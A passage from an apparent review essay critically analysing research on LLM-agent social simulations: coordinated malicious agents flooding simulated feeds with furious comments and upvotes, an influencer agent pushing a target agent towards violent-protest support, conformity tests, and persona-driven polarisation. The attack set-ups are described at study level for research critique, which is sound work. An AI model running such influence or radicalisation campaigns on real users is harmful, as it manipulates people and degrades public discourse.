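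Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, removed the advantage of reach and measured opinion directly. Each of their networks had 12 ordinary agents, with stances from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support). In each of five rounds, every agent saw four posts by other ordinary agents and one by an attacker. In some runs a single account wrote all the attacking posts. In others, four accounts each wrote their own version of the same argument, and the platform rotated these among readers. Either way, the attack received exactly 60 views. The outcome was the average movement towards the attacker's side:

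movement = mean of (s × final stance) − mean of (s × initial stance)

Here, s is 1 if the attack argues for the proposal and −1 if it argues against it. On four small models, four accounts moved the agents 0.057 further than one account, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.125. On three larger models, four accounts moved the agents 0.040 less than one account, with an interval from −0.113 to 0.035. Both intervals include zero, and the largest increase in either interval, 0.125, is about 2% of the six-point range.

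This suggests that much of a coordinated group's power comes from the extra exposure it gets. However, no agent saw more than one attacking post in a round, so none faced several attackers agreeing at once, whereas readers of the hospital story would.

Tests of conformity come closer to that situation. In one set-up in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B conformed 32.6% of the time when three other agents agreed and 69.9% of the time when six did. In another of the paper's set-ups, Qwen2-72B conformed less to six agents (30.0%) than to five (39.9%). *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested more recent models and found that ten others often had no more influence than five. If the pressure to agree levels off once a few others agree, most of the fifty accounts in the hospital example would add reach but little further pressure.

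### Strengthening a view and changing one

Reinforcement strengthens a view someone already holds, while persuasion moves them towards a new one. The outraged hospital story could reinforce the anger of users who already distrust the managers and persuade users who had never thought about them.

Reinforcing a user's view and persuading a user to change it can have opposite effects on opinion polarisation. For example, if two users hold opinions of 0.4 and −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, the variance is 0.16. If an attacker reinforces the first user's view until it reaches 0.8, the variance rises to 0.36. If the attacker instead persuades the second user to move to 0.4, the variance falls to zero.

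*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh et al., 2026) compared reinforcement and persuasion in conversations between two agents, both running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The target agent played one of 3,309 personas based on respondents to the long-running US General Social Survey. The influencer agent spent 30 turns trying to make one of the target's beliefs more extreme. For reinforcement (the paper's term is "resonance"), the influencer worked on a belief it had identified as important to the target, such as the belief that retirement improves quality of life. For persuasion, it promoted the belief that the target found least appealing on a list of ten. In the control conversations, the influencer discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

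Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was and how warmly it felt towards supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give to the cause, whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war. They kept these questions out of the conversation so that the answers could not influence what followed. For each of the six measures, they calculated:

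Δ = (reinforcement − its control) − (persuasion − its control)

For example, the target might rate a belief's importance at 4.6 out of 5 after reinforcement and 4.0 after a neutral conversation about it. If the ratings for the other belief were 2.3 after persuasion and 2.0 after its control, Δ would be 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

Both methods raised all six measures above their controls, although persuasion had a small effect on support for violent protest, which appeared only after about ten turns. Reinforcement had the larger effect on every measure (Δ was positive), and the same was true on another small model, Qwen3-8B. Seckin and colleagues plot these effects as curves but give no figures in the text, so the direction of the result is much clearer than its size.

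The comparison also favours reinforcement, because the persuasion condition uses trivial preferences, such as violets over roses or mountains over beaches, that few personas would plausibly fight over. Reinforcement may have done better partly because its subjects were more serious. A fairer test would use the same belief with some targets who care about it and others who do not. The influencers also never had to win over a target who firmly held the opposite view, as political persuasion usually requires.

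Δ was also, oddly, positive from the start of the conversation. Seckin and colleagues attribute this to the target's stronger initial attachment to the important belief, but the neutral conversation was about the same belief, so subtracting its result should have cancelled any effect of that attachment. Either the influencer's first messages already had an effect, or the groups differed before the conversation began. The later increase in Δ is better evidence for reinforcement than the fact that Δ was positive.

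Some of the apparent radicalisation may also be imitation. The influencer's instructions gave it extreme values for warmth, time and money, the same quantities that the questionnaire measured, whereas the neutral partner had middling values or zeros. A target that copied its partner's figures would therefore look radicalised. Imitation cannot easily explain why reinforcement had a larger effect than persuasion, since the influencer had the same extreme values in both, but it could inflate both effects. The researchers argue that the numbers did not merely drift, because the target's answers also rose for a related belief and stayed low for the unimportant one. However, some of the related beliefs were close to paraphrases. In one pair, one belief linked satisfying jobs to well-being and the other linked meaningful work to mental health and happiness.

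*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* separately found that models readily conformed to an answer close to the one they would have given anyway, but hardly at all to a distant one. The researchers suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could therefore lead a model to a position it would have rejected at first. A user who began by thinking that the hospital was badly prepared might come to think that its managers were negligent, and later that they were malicious. Whether this counts as reinforcement or persuasion depends on how far apart the measurements are, so an experiment needs to record each user's opinion before the attack and repeatedly during it.

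## What one controlled experiment found: emotion worsened, extremity barely differed

Lin and colleagues ran two simulated networks, one with malicious agents and one without, and scored ordinary users' comments over 30 time steps. At the end, the attacked network's sentiment score was 8.3 points lower, so its users wrote in a gloomier or angrier tone. Its viewpoint extremity was only 0.4 points higher, less than the standard deviation of either score. Extremity had more than doubled in both networks since the first step.

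Lin and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test a defence, and most of their discussion compares the defended network with the attacked one. They give a few lines to the network without attackers, which is the only baseline for measuring what the attackers added.

### The users and the news

Lin and colleagues selected 200 "neutral" personas from Nemotron-Personas, a dataset of synthetic profiles of people in the US, to supply the 50 ordinary users. The two backbone models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote almost equal numbers of comments. At each time step a user could take up to five to eight actions in response to the feed. Users also wrote their own posts, which were roughly 60 to 150 words long and had to react to at least one concrete detail in the feed.

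The news came from NELA-GT, a collection of articles for misinformation research, and from a set of fake news about COVID-19. It included versions of some real items that had been made more extreme. Factual clarifications came four steps after the news, starting at step 5.

### The attack

The attackers focused on negative news from a rolling window of three time steps. For each item, the program drew 15 of 200 malicious personas and had each write a comment. In every round it then upvoted two of these comments, preferring very extreme ones, which moved them up the thread.

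One of the malicious personas is a 73-year-old "Conspiracy Theory Amplifier" from San Antonio who mocks empathy and publishes fake polls. The prompt specifies fewer than 40 words of rage, disgust, despair or defiance, with swearing and capital letters and no need for accuracy. A second prompt, for particularly toxic comments, prioritises spreading negativity over making logical arguments. Both prompts include only the first 200 characters of the post under attack, so an attacker may see only part of the story it is denouncing.

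Under these prompts, the attackers must challenge "mainstream narratives" and treat moderation as cowardice, but they have no instructions about which policy to support or oppose. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, by contrast, the operators all had to promote one candidate.

The attack was heavy. Lin and colleagues reported 1,740 comments by malicious agents and 3,898 by ordinary users in a run that also included their defence, or about one malicious comment for every 2.2 ordinary ones. The malicious comments correspond to 116 rounds of 15.

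### Scores with and without attackers

The table gives the average scores for ordinary users' comments, with standard deviations. All three scales run from 0 to 100, and a higher sentiment score means a more positive tone.

| Step | Sentiment, no attackers | Sentiment, attackers | Toxicity, no attackers | Toxicity, attackers | Extremity, no attackers | Extremity, attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
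| 1 | 57.0 ± 4.1 | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 3.3 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 0.5 | 19.9 ± 4.2 | 19.5 ± 1.8 |
| 5 | 41.2 ± 2.5 | 42.1 ± 3.5 | 4.7 ± 0.3 | 6.1 ± 0.7 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 31.1 ± 2.9 |
| 10 | 36.2 ± 4.9 | 33.1 ± 3.7 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 8.0 ± 1.2 | 40.2 ± 2.7 | 37.8 ± 3.1 |
| 20 | 36.2 ± 4.6 | 27.1 ± 1.7 | 7.8 ± 0.1 | 9.2 ± 0.6 | 41.8 ± 2.6 | 43.1 ± 2.2 |
| 30 | 33.4 ± 3.0 | 25.1 ± 1.3 | 8.2 ± 0.1 | 9.7 ± 0.6 | 44.7 ± 0.8 | 45.1 ± 1.7 |

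The two networks started with almost the same scores. Sentiment then fell steeply in both, and most of the gap between them opened after step 10. The network without attackers scored higher on extremity at steps 5 and 10, by 3.5 and 2.4 points, but the attacked network scored slightly higher at steps 20 and 30.

One level on the sentiment scale is 25 points, so a gap of 8.3 is equivalent to one comment in three moving down a level, for example from "Neutral" to "Negative". The gap of 0.4 in extremity is equivalent to about one comment in sixty moving up a level.

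Without the second network, the attack would look far more powerful:

| Measure | Change from step 1 to step 30, attackers | Same change, no attackers | Added effect of the adversary at step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −31.2 | −23.6 | −8.3 |
| Toxicity | +6.0 | +4.9 | +1.5 |
| Extremity | +25.6 | +24.8 | +0.4 |

The last column compares the two networks at step 30. It differs slightly from the first column minus the second because the networks were not quite identical at step 1. Extremity rose by 25.6 points in the attacked network, but nearly all of that rise also happened without the attackers. A researcher who had run only the attacked network could easily have blamed them for it. The attackers account for about a quarter of the fall in sentiment.

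Lin and colleagues acknowledge that polarisation can emerge without an adversary, citing the score of 44.7. But they describe the attacked network as failing to recover after the clarification, with sentiment deteriorating and extremity rising, and suggest that corrections come too late once amplification has taken hold. The sentiment scores partly support this explanation, since sentiment fell by 17.0 points from step 5 to step 30 with attackers and by 7.8 without. The extremity scores don't support it, because extremity also rose by 10.1 points after the clarification in the network without attackers, and the two networks finished level.

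Some other attack experiments also rely on comparison with the initial state, which is misleading here. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, gave five of 104 agents fixed, extreme views on a congressional election. When GPT-5.5 played all the agents, the average rating moved 2.8 points from its initial value towards the extremists' on a seven-point scale. The researchers treat this movement as the effect of introducing the extremists. Ratings moved towards the extremists' position on every question, which random drift would be unlikely to produce. But some of the movement could have happened without the extremists, and only a run of the election simulation without them would show how much.

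### How many runs?

The standard deviations in the table are hard to use because Lin and colleagues do not state how many runs each average is based on. They presumably measure variation between runs, in which case the uncertainty in each average depends on that number. They cannot measure variation among individual comments, because sentiment labels spaced 25 points apart would vary by far more than 1.3.

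Chen and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, and Michailidis and colleagues used ten for each setting. The next table shows the 95% confidence intervals that a standard formula (Welch's method) would give for the added effects with three seeds and with ten.

| Added effect at step 30 | With three runs per condition | With ten runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: −8.3 | −14.7 to −1.9 | −10.5 to −6.1 |
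| Toxicity: +1.5 | 0.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Extremity: +0.4 | −3.2 to 4.0 | −0.9 to 1.7 |

Both columns exclude zero for the fall in sentiment, although with three runs the fall could range from trivial to very large. The toxicity result is borderline with three runs. For extremity, both columns include zero and a small rise. Even the largest value in the extremity row, 4.0 points, is less than a sixth of the rise without attackers, so "barely differed" is a fair description either way.

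More runs would be worth doing. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times and compared it with matched periods from Voat, a real forum similar to Reddit. Mean toxicity was 0.143 in the simulation (99% interval 0.135 to 0.151) and 0.119 on Voat (0.108 to 0.129). Thirty runs were enough to separate two averages 0.024 apart, or 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, but the attackers' effect on toxicity is smaller than that.

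### What happened between the snapshots

Because the scores are running averages, they understate late changes. If users wrote equal numbers of scored comments at every step, some arithmetic can recover the average for each period. For steps 21 to 30 the formula is:

average for steps 21–30 = (30 × score at step 30 − 20 × score at step 20) ÷ 10

For extremity, this gives (30 × 44.7 − 20 × 41.8) ÷ 10 = 50.5 without attackers and 49.1 with them. The same method works for the earlier periods.

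| Steps | Sentiment, no attackers | Sentiment, attackers | Toxicity, no attackers | Toxicity, attackers | Extremity, no attackers | Extremity, attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 34.6 | 31.1 |
| 6–10 | 31.2 | 24.1 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 45.8 | 44.5 |
| 11–20 | 36.2 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 43.4 | 48.4 |
| 21–30 | 27.8 | 21.1 | 9.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 | 49.1 |

These figures are rough. The calculation triples any error in the score at step 30 and doubles any error in the score at step 20, and users may well have commented more at some steps than at others. The difference of 1.4 points in the last period is therefore not meaningful.

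Sentiment in the attacked network dropped to a low level within ten steps and stayed there. In the other network it recovered somewhat in steps 11 to 20 and then fell again, so the gap between the two was 15.1 points in steps 11 to 20 but only 6.7 in steps 21 to 30. Thirty steps are too few to tell whether the gap would last. The attackers may have brought forward a decline that was coming anyway, in which case a run of 60 steps might end with no gap, or the gap might have settled at around seven points.

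Extremity shows a hint of the same pattern. The attacked network was 5.0 points more extreme in steps 11 to 20, and then the other network caught up. The difference may equally be noise, but if it is real, the attack made users more extreme sooner and had no visible effect on how extreme they eventually became.

### Users written to be swayed

Lin and colleagues describe the ordinary users as a neutral background for evaluating the attack, but their system prompt casts each one as "a passionate and emotionally expressive social media user". They also instruct the users to let current posts and comments actively shape their emotion, to mirror other people's style when suitable, and to adjust their own intensity. So a model that simply follows these instructions will write more emotionally when a thread fills with short, furious comments.

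The personas have a similar effect. Robert, a 35-year-old delivery person from Missouri, has a "thoughtful but impressionable" tone and "switches tone based on how others respond". Anita, a mechanic in Kentucky, seeks the middle ground but leans towards compelling narratives. According to the researchers' summary of all 200 personas, their attitudes depend strongly on friends' reactions, apparent group consensus and what becomes acceptable in the comments, and the local emotional atmosphere can nudge their responses.

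Both networks used these prompts and this pool of personas, so the instructions alone cannot create a gap between them. They can widen one, however, because an instruction to mirror others has more effect when those others are furious. The 8.3-point gap is therefore an estimate for users prompted to be suggestible. Stubborn or bored users might have shown a much smaller gap. Testing this would require two more networks, one attacked and one not, with the lines about mirroring and emotion removed from the prompt.

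Some evidence from other simulations suggests that hostility spreads between agents. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of a comment and the toxicity of the replies to it. An inflammatory topic could make both the comment and the reply toxic, so the correlation doesn't prove that agents influence each other, although the researchers take it as proof. A second result is more persuasive. When the researchers grouped the five most toxic agents with the least toxic one, the agents, including the mild one, became significantly more toxic than they had been in the full population. This fits the rise in negative emotion under attack, and it happened without any upvoting.

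How strongly agents respond probably depends on what their prompts contain. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, agents whose persona was "moderately toxic" wrote more toxic comments than those with "no toxicity", who wrote more toxic comments than those with "absolutely no toxicity". Michailidis and colleagues found that a few sentences in a persona could change the shape of a whole network.

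The personas may also explain part of the rise in extremity in both networks. The researchers say these users avoid committing to extreme stances early on and often wait to see how a discussion develops. Their extremity scores will therefore tend to start low and can only rise once they take a position.

### The nurse and the Bermuda headline

To follow individuals, Lin and colleagues picked three ordinary users in each run and asked them about one adversarial news item at the start of every step. The program did not add the answers to the users' memories, so the questions could not influence what they did next. In the published example, Rocio, a 69-year-old nurse from Vermont, was asked about a headline alleging that Bermuda had no COVID-19 cases and that its government had a financial motive for keeping tourists locked down.

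In the attacked network, Rocio seemed to lose trust over time. At first she called the story awful and hoped it wasn't true. By step 10 she found it hard to know what to believe. At step 30 she said the story "makes my blood boil" and that it no longer surprised her.

Lin and colleagues compare it with Rocio's answers in the defended network, where she came to demand audits and documents, but they do not show her answers in the network without attackers. She might have grown just as bitter there, since the average user's sentiment also fell a long way. Some of her doubt also came from her persona, which includes the trait "slips into doubt when threads turn combative". The remark about not knowing what to believe appears in the defended run too, in almost the same words, at step 1.

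### Why tone moved and extremity did not

The attackers were prompted to express fury and discouraged from arguing. The simplest explanation for the result is that ordinary users who read their comments saw anger but few reasons to adopt more extreme views. If so, the result would not apply to attackers who argue for a position.

Extremity may also have had little room to rise, because small models playing mild, hesitant people may rarely write anything more one-sided than what these networks contained by step 30. The scale itself had plenty of room above 45, and GPT-4o-mini's labels could show a difference between conditions, since the defended network finished at 31.1. Attacking a network whose extremity stays at 20 when left alone would be a much better test.

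The grader might also explain part of the 8.3-point change in sentiment, if GPT-4o-mini gives lower scores to text that contains swearing. But toxicity rose by only 1.5 points, to 9.7, even though the attackers were told to swear and the ordinary users were told to mirror them. The users don't seem to have picked up much of the attackers' vocabulary, so swearing probably accounts for a small part of the change at most.

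These results come from two small models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, that are well behind current ones. In the election experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus all shifted by 2.8 to 2.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 0.9. Because models can differ this much, a null result from the two small models is weak evidence of how users played by another model would react.

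### Whether the two networks were comparable

Lin and colleagues scored only posts with more than 50 comments, and the attack may have changed which posts qualified. They applied the threshold to comments in general before selecting those by ordinary users. If malicious comments count towards the threshold, an attacked post starts with 15 and needs only 36 more from ordinary users. If the attackers return at each step of the three-step window, it has perhaps 45 malicious comments and needs only 6 more. Without attackers, the same post needs 51 comments from 50 users, so at least one user has to comment twice.

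The scores for the unattacked network would then come only from the threads that ordinary users found most absorbing, which may well be the most one-sided. The scores for the attacked network would also include duller threads that attackers had made longer. This difference could hide a real effect on extremity. It could also exaggerate the effect on sentiment, because the attackers chose negative news and so added more gloomy subjects to the sample. Scoring the same news items in both networks, however many comments each drew, would remove the problem.

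Lin and colleagues define the first condition as having no adversary, which rules out malicious accounts but may not rule out extremised news. If both networks received the extremised news, the 8.3 points measure the effect of hostile comments and upvotes alone. If only the attacked network received it, the 8.3 points combine that effect with the effect of angrier news. The result for extremity would then be more surprising, because users exposed to both malicious accounts and more extreme headlines ended up no more extreme than users exposed to neither. In either case, the experiment does not separate the effect of falsehood from that of extreme wording.

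Scores for logical fallacies, a category that includes appeals to emotion, suggest that the networks may have differed in some unplanned way. At step 5, GPT-4o-mini found fallacies in 35.1% of ordinary users' comments without attackers present and 20.1% with attackers. At step 10, it found them in 40.1% and 28.7%. By step 30, the rates were similar, at 36.1% and 37.2%, and the networks were also within a point of each other on overall argument quality and the use of checkable evidence.

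There is no obvious reason why 15 abusive users would make the others reason better for ten steps. The difference could be due to chance if there were only a few runs. It could also come from differences in the news each network received or in which threads passed the 50-comment threshold, and either of those would affect the extremity scores too. Another team could use the code Lin and colleagues released to rerun both networks on one fixed list of news items and see whether the early gap in fallacies disappears.

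## Why simulated networks polarise without an adversary

Baseline drift is the change in a simulated network over time when no adversary is present. In Lin and colleagues' network without an adversary, viewpoint extremity more than doubled in 30 steps. In other networks without attackers, users have split into opposing political camps or almost stopped following anyone from the other party. One explanation is that agents seek out like-minded agents and become firmer in their views after hearing from them. A rival explanation is that the split is already present in the personas, the text descriptions that define each agent. Which explanation is right matters for attack experiments, because if the personas alone divide a network, attackers can add little further division.

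### From mostly neutral to two camps

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 agents that had no age, job, temperament or other background. Each agent had an opinion on a single issue (party preference, gun control or an abortion ban) and links to about four other agents. Opinions lay on a five-point scale from left to right, and 40% of the agents began neutral.

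In each round, the model first wrote a short message arguing for the agent's current opinion. It then read that opinion and message alongside those of a contact, and judged whether the agent would enjoy talking to the contact further. If not, the program assigned a new partner at random. The model then wrote a message to persuade the partner. Finally, it read the messages the agent had received and chose the agent's opinion again from the five options.

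The distribution of opinions changed shape within ten rounds. By the end, neutral agents made up 22.5% of the network on party preference, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the rest had split into left-leaning and right-leaning camps. The share of interactions within a camp grew to between 2.6 and 4.8 times its initial level, and ended at 48.5% to 88.3%.

To test whether the choice of partner mattered, Piao and colleagues ran one version in which agents always talked to random partners and another in which they kept their original contacts. Both versions produced one dominant camp, with 75% of the agents, instead of two balanced ones. This is good evidence that the network helps create the split. An agent that can leave a partner it disagrees with keeps hearing from its own side, which presumably allows a smaller camp to survive.

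The paper's "polarization level" is a poor guide to this difference because it measures how extreme agents' opinions are, regardless of side. The claim that two camps formed therefore depends on the full distributions of opinion.

Arguments with opponents seem to have contributed little to polarisation. Piao and colleagues describe a backfire effect, in which messages from the other camp make an agent more extreme, but they saw it in only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents. Contact with more radical members of an agent's own camp had a clearer effect on all three issues.

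According to Frontier's *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (2026), *Nature Communications* published the study on 8 October 2026 under a title that no longer calls the polarisation human-like. The preprint's argument for calling it human-like was rather weak. Its simulated camps differed from recent Twitter data by an average of 0.21, while the real datasets it had collected differed from one another by an average of 0.45. But neutral users made up between 3% and 43% of those datasets, so many simulated results would have looked human by that standard.

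### Did the prompts discourage neutrality?

Piao and colleagues recognised that the model had its own political leanings. With GPT-3.5, which they used for the main experiments, the left-leaning camp was always larger. They then paired agents who already shared an opinion and had them exchange one round of messages. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left, but left-leaning agents did not switch. Neither agent in a right-leaning pair was supposed to argue for the left, so the change must have come from the model.

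This happened because the model's messages often contradicted the opinion in its prompt. For example, a supposedly neutral agent declared strong support for the Democratic Party. The researchers added a self-check in which the model reread its output and tried again if it was inconsistent. On average, more than 60% of opinion updates needed another attempt. With the check in place, the two camps were about the same size, but agents still moved away from the middle.

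The researchers attribute polarisation to free interaction, not to the model's bias. The balanced camps show that a left-wing lean is not the cause, but they don't rule out a bias against neutrality, which would push agents towards both sides. The self-check reduced inconsistency by 9.4% to 52.2%, so about half of it remained even in the best case.

The wording of the prompts may have created such a bias. They describe the agent as someone who cares about the issue and ask for persuasive messages. On party preference, the neutral option is to have no tendency, but the prompt for updating opinions begins by asking, "Have you been persuaded to decide your tendency", so the model has to reject the question's premise to stay neutral. The prompts don't tell agents to prefer their own side, but they probably encourage it by asking, directly after the two opinions, whether the agent would *enjoy*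 a conversation. Asking whether the conversation would be useful might have produced a more mixed network.

Piao and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama-3, and agents polarised each time, although with Llama-3 the larger camp was on the right. They excluded Claude 3 because it answered only about 10% of the political questions. The result is not specific to GPT-3.5, but changing the model does not test the effect of the prompts. A simulation with plainer questions would be more informative than one with a fifth model.

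### Why an earlier experiment found agreement

In a 2023 simulation by Chuang and colleagues, ten agents drifted towards accurate views, although they ran on the same family of models. Each began with an opinion from −2 to 2 on a claim known to be true or false, such as that global warming is a hoax. Two agents started at each of the five values, so the average was 0 and the standard deviation 1.49. By the end, the average was −1.33 for false claims and 0.52 for true ones, so the agents moved much further towards rejecting false claims than towards accepting true ones.

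The agents' answers still moved towards the accurate view when the researchers repeatedly asked for their opinions without letting them interact. In another run, all ten agents started out convinced that global warming was a hoax. The group had no dissenters to persuade them, but they still finished at an average of −1.3.

Chuang and colleagues then instructed agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits one's beliefs and discount the rest. The weak version made agents less likely to believe contrary information, and the strong version told them to dismiss it completely. The table gives the final standard deviation of opinions, averaged over 15 topics, for agents that kept a full record of past exchanges.

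| Instruction | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation bias | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 |

The paper describes the last row as fragmentation, which is true only in comparison with the first row. Compared with the starting value of 1.49, opinions on false claims had still moved closer together, and opinions on true claims were about as far apart as before. The strong instruction to ignore all disagreement mostly stopped agents from converging, as one would expect, rather than splitting a united group. Agents that kept a running summary of their experience ended slightly further apart, at 1.33 and 1.65, so at most one of the four cases showed a modest increase from the start.

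The contrast with Piao and colleagues is better explained by who talked to whom than by subject matter. Chuang and colleagues drew every pair at random from the whole group, and when Piao and colleagues did the same, one camp took over. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a third experiment that fits this pattern. Its agents were all alike, each in effect debated with the whole group, and they came to agree. Subject matter explains less. Global warming has a correct answer and gun control does not, but Piao and colleagues report that a simulation about the flat Earth theory, which also has a correct answer, supported their findings too.

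*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reported that agents also became biased towards extreme stances when researchers placed them in echo chambers, instead of letting them build their own as Piao and colleagues did.

Group size may also have played a part. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) found that interaction between language models can magnify a model's bias, create a new one or reverse an existing preference, and that these effects do not grow steadily with the number of agents. Chuang and colleagues saw the same trends with 20 agents as with 10, and Piao and colleagues saw the same trends with 2,000 as with 1,000. Neither comparison covers groups of between 20 and 1,000 agents.

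### Party lines on a minimal platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, studied a different kind of polarisation, in who follows whom. They built personas for 500 agents from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. GPT-4o-mini played the agents for 10,000 steps on a platform where they could only post, repost and follow. The personas stayed the same, so the agents' politics could not become more extreme, and only the links between them could change.

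The researchers measured partisan sorting with the E–I index, which compares external links (between parties) with internal links (within a party):

E–I index = (external links − internal links) ÷ (external links + internal links)

An E–I index of −1 means that nobody follows anyone from the other party, and 0 means that half of all links cross party lines. The index averaged −0.84 over five runs, so 8% of links crossed party lines, calculated as (1 − 0.84) ÷ 2.

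Attention was also very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75 to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one account has almost everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg also report that the platform amplified extreme voices, but this result is much weaker. Users' partisanship correlated with their follower counts at 0.11 and with reposts at 0.09, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation in attention. In one of the five runs, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.03.

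The researchers argue that these patterns arise without a recommendation algorithm, from a loop between sharing and following. When an agent reposts something it agrees with, its followers see the post, and some of them repost it and follow its author. Agents can follow someone only when they have just reposted that person's post, and they do so about three times in four, so any partisan preference in reposting directly affects who follows whom. On real platforms, people can also follow accounts, such as a relative's or a football club's, without endorsing a post first.

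The claim about the algorithm also needs qualifying, because the feed used a simple form of recommendation based on engagement. Five of the ten posts in each agent's feed came from accounts it followed, and the other five were popular posts from strangers. When the researchers replaced the popular posts with recent ones, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, but partisan sorting did not decrease. The popular posts therefore explain much of the inequality in attention but little or none of the segregation.

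Attention was much more even in the network that Piao and colleagues grew, which had no popularity-based feed. The 20 most popular agents had only 9.38 incoming links each, against an average of about 4. Links scattered at random among 1,000 agents would give the top 20 about 9.6 each, so chance alone could explain their popularity. Piao and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as scale-free, meaning that a few hubs attract far more links than everyone else.

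### Taking the politics out of the persona

The personas that Larooij and Törnberg used contained a lot of political text, and Michailidis and colleagues, including Törnberg, tested how much of the segregation came from it. They used the same platform, with 500 agents, 5,000 steps and ten random seeds per setting. They first deleted the lists of people and groups that the agent loves or hates, then the statement of party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat", and finally the sentence about how the agent voted in 2020. Even after all three deletions, the personas still included the agent's ideology, for example that it was slightly liberal, and the national problems it considered most important.

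Before the simulation started, the agents answered questions about both parties, each in a separate call to the model. When they were given full personas, the average gap between their ratings of their own party and the other one was 15 points wider than in the survey answers the researchers had used to build the personas. The agents had not yet read any posts or had any contact with each other, so interaction cannot explain the wider gap.

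The rule for writing the love and hate lists partly explains the polarisation. If a survey respondent rated a group 90 or more out of 100, the persona described the agent as loving that group, and if the rating was 10 or less, as hating it. The wording was therefore the same for a respondent who gave the opposing party a 10 and one who gave it a 0. When the researchers deleted the lists, the gap matched the survey.

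The same deletion had no effect on the network, as the next table shows. Each row removes one more kind of sentence.

| Persona | Warmth gap between parties | Traits ascribed to each party | Links between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points wider than the survey | Nearly all good for own party, all bad for the other | Virtually none |
| No love and hate lists | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
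| No party identity either | Narrower than the survey | Less one-sided | Republicans near the real rate |
| No vote either | Narrower still | Less one-sided | Democrats near the real rate too |

The party label therefore seems to have the most influence on whom agents follow, even though a list of hated people and groups sounds more divisive. Telling a model "You are a strong Democrat" is apparently enough to make it avoid Republicans.

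Lack of exposure cannot explain the segregation either. The main results came from a feed in which an algorithm picked half of the posts, favouring authors from the opposing party. Agents with full personas saw plenty of posts from the other side and ignored them.

Michailidis and colleagues also distinguished between an agent's internal persona, which appears only in that agent's prompts, and its public biography, which other agents see when they decide whether to follow it. Deleting partisan sentences from only the biographies changed little. The agents' own partisan instructions evidently mattered more than the partisan descriptions they saw in others' biographies, although posts may also have revealed their authors' politics.

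The most direct benchmark for the network is a study of about 4,000 US legislators on Twitter, in which 21.5% of connections crossed party lines, equivalent to an E–I index of −0.57. Even a simulation that matched it would have nearly four in five links within a party. The researchers therefore overstate the change when they write that deletion moved the network towards "almost full integration", at least if legislators are the right comparison.

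A second benchmark comes from people who followed politicians on Twitter during the 2012 election. Among them, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. After all three deletions, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said in the questionnaire that they would follow someone from the other party. This compares stated intentions with actual behaviour, and neither politicians nor their followers are typical users, so Michailidis and colleagues treat the figures as rough guides.

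No version of the persona matched every benchmark. The version that reproduced the survey's warmth gap left the network almost completely segregated, and the version in which Democratic agents followed enough Republicans to match the benchmark made the warmth gap too narrow. A researcher who checked only the warmth gap or only who followed whom could have judged an inaccurate persona realistic.

One objection to the method is that real Democrats know they are Democrats, so a simulation that becomes realistic only when its agents do not know their party may have one error cancelling another. The network results alone cannot settle this, because they show that the outcome is very sensitive to a few sentences in the prompt but not which sentences belong there. The questionnaire is better evidence of distortion because it compares agents with the people they represent.

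Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey asks everyone about politics, including people who rarely think about it, but in a persona every answer becomes an instruction that applies at all times. To test whether other interests would reduce the political sorting, they told half of the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. Political segregation stayed the same. As the researchers removed the political sentences from the personas, however, the agents increasingly sorted themselves by their attitude to soccer, though never as strongly as they had by party. Few people would choose their news sources according to their views on soccer, so this supports the idea that the model gives too much weight to whatever distinguishes one agent from another.

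The results were consistent across four models, including GPT-5.4-mini. They also fit earlier work by Chang and colleagues, which Michailidis and colleagues cite. In that study, a language model read a list of personas and generated an entire social network in one pass, with no posts, reposts or feedback between them. The model still substantially overestimated how much people connect with others on their own political side, and party affiliation predicted links better than age, race, gender or religion. A model can therefore produce segregation without a loop between sharing and following, though the loop may make it worse.

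### A tendency to exaggerate

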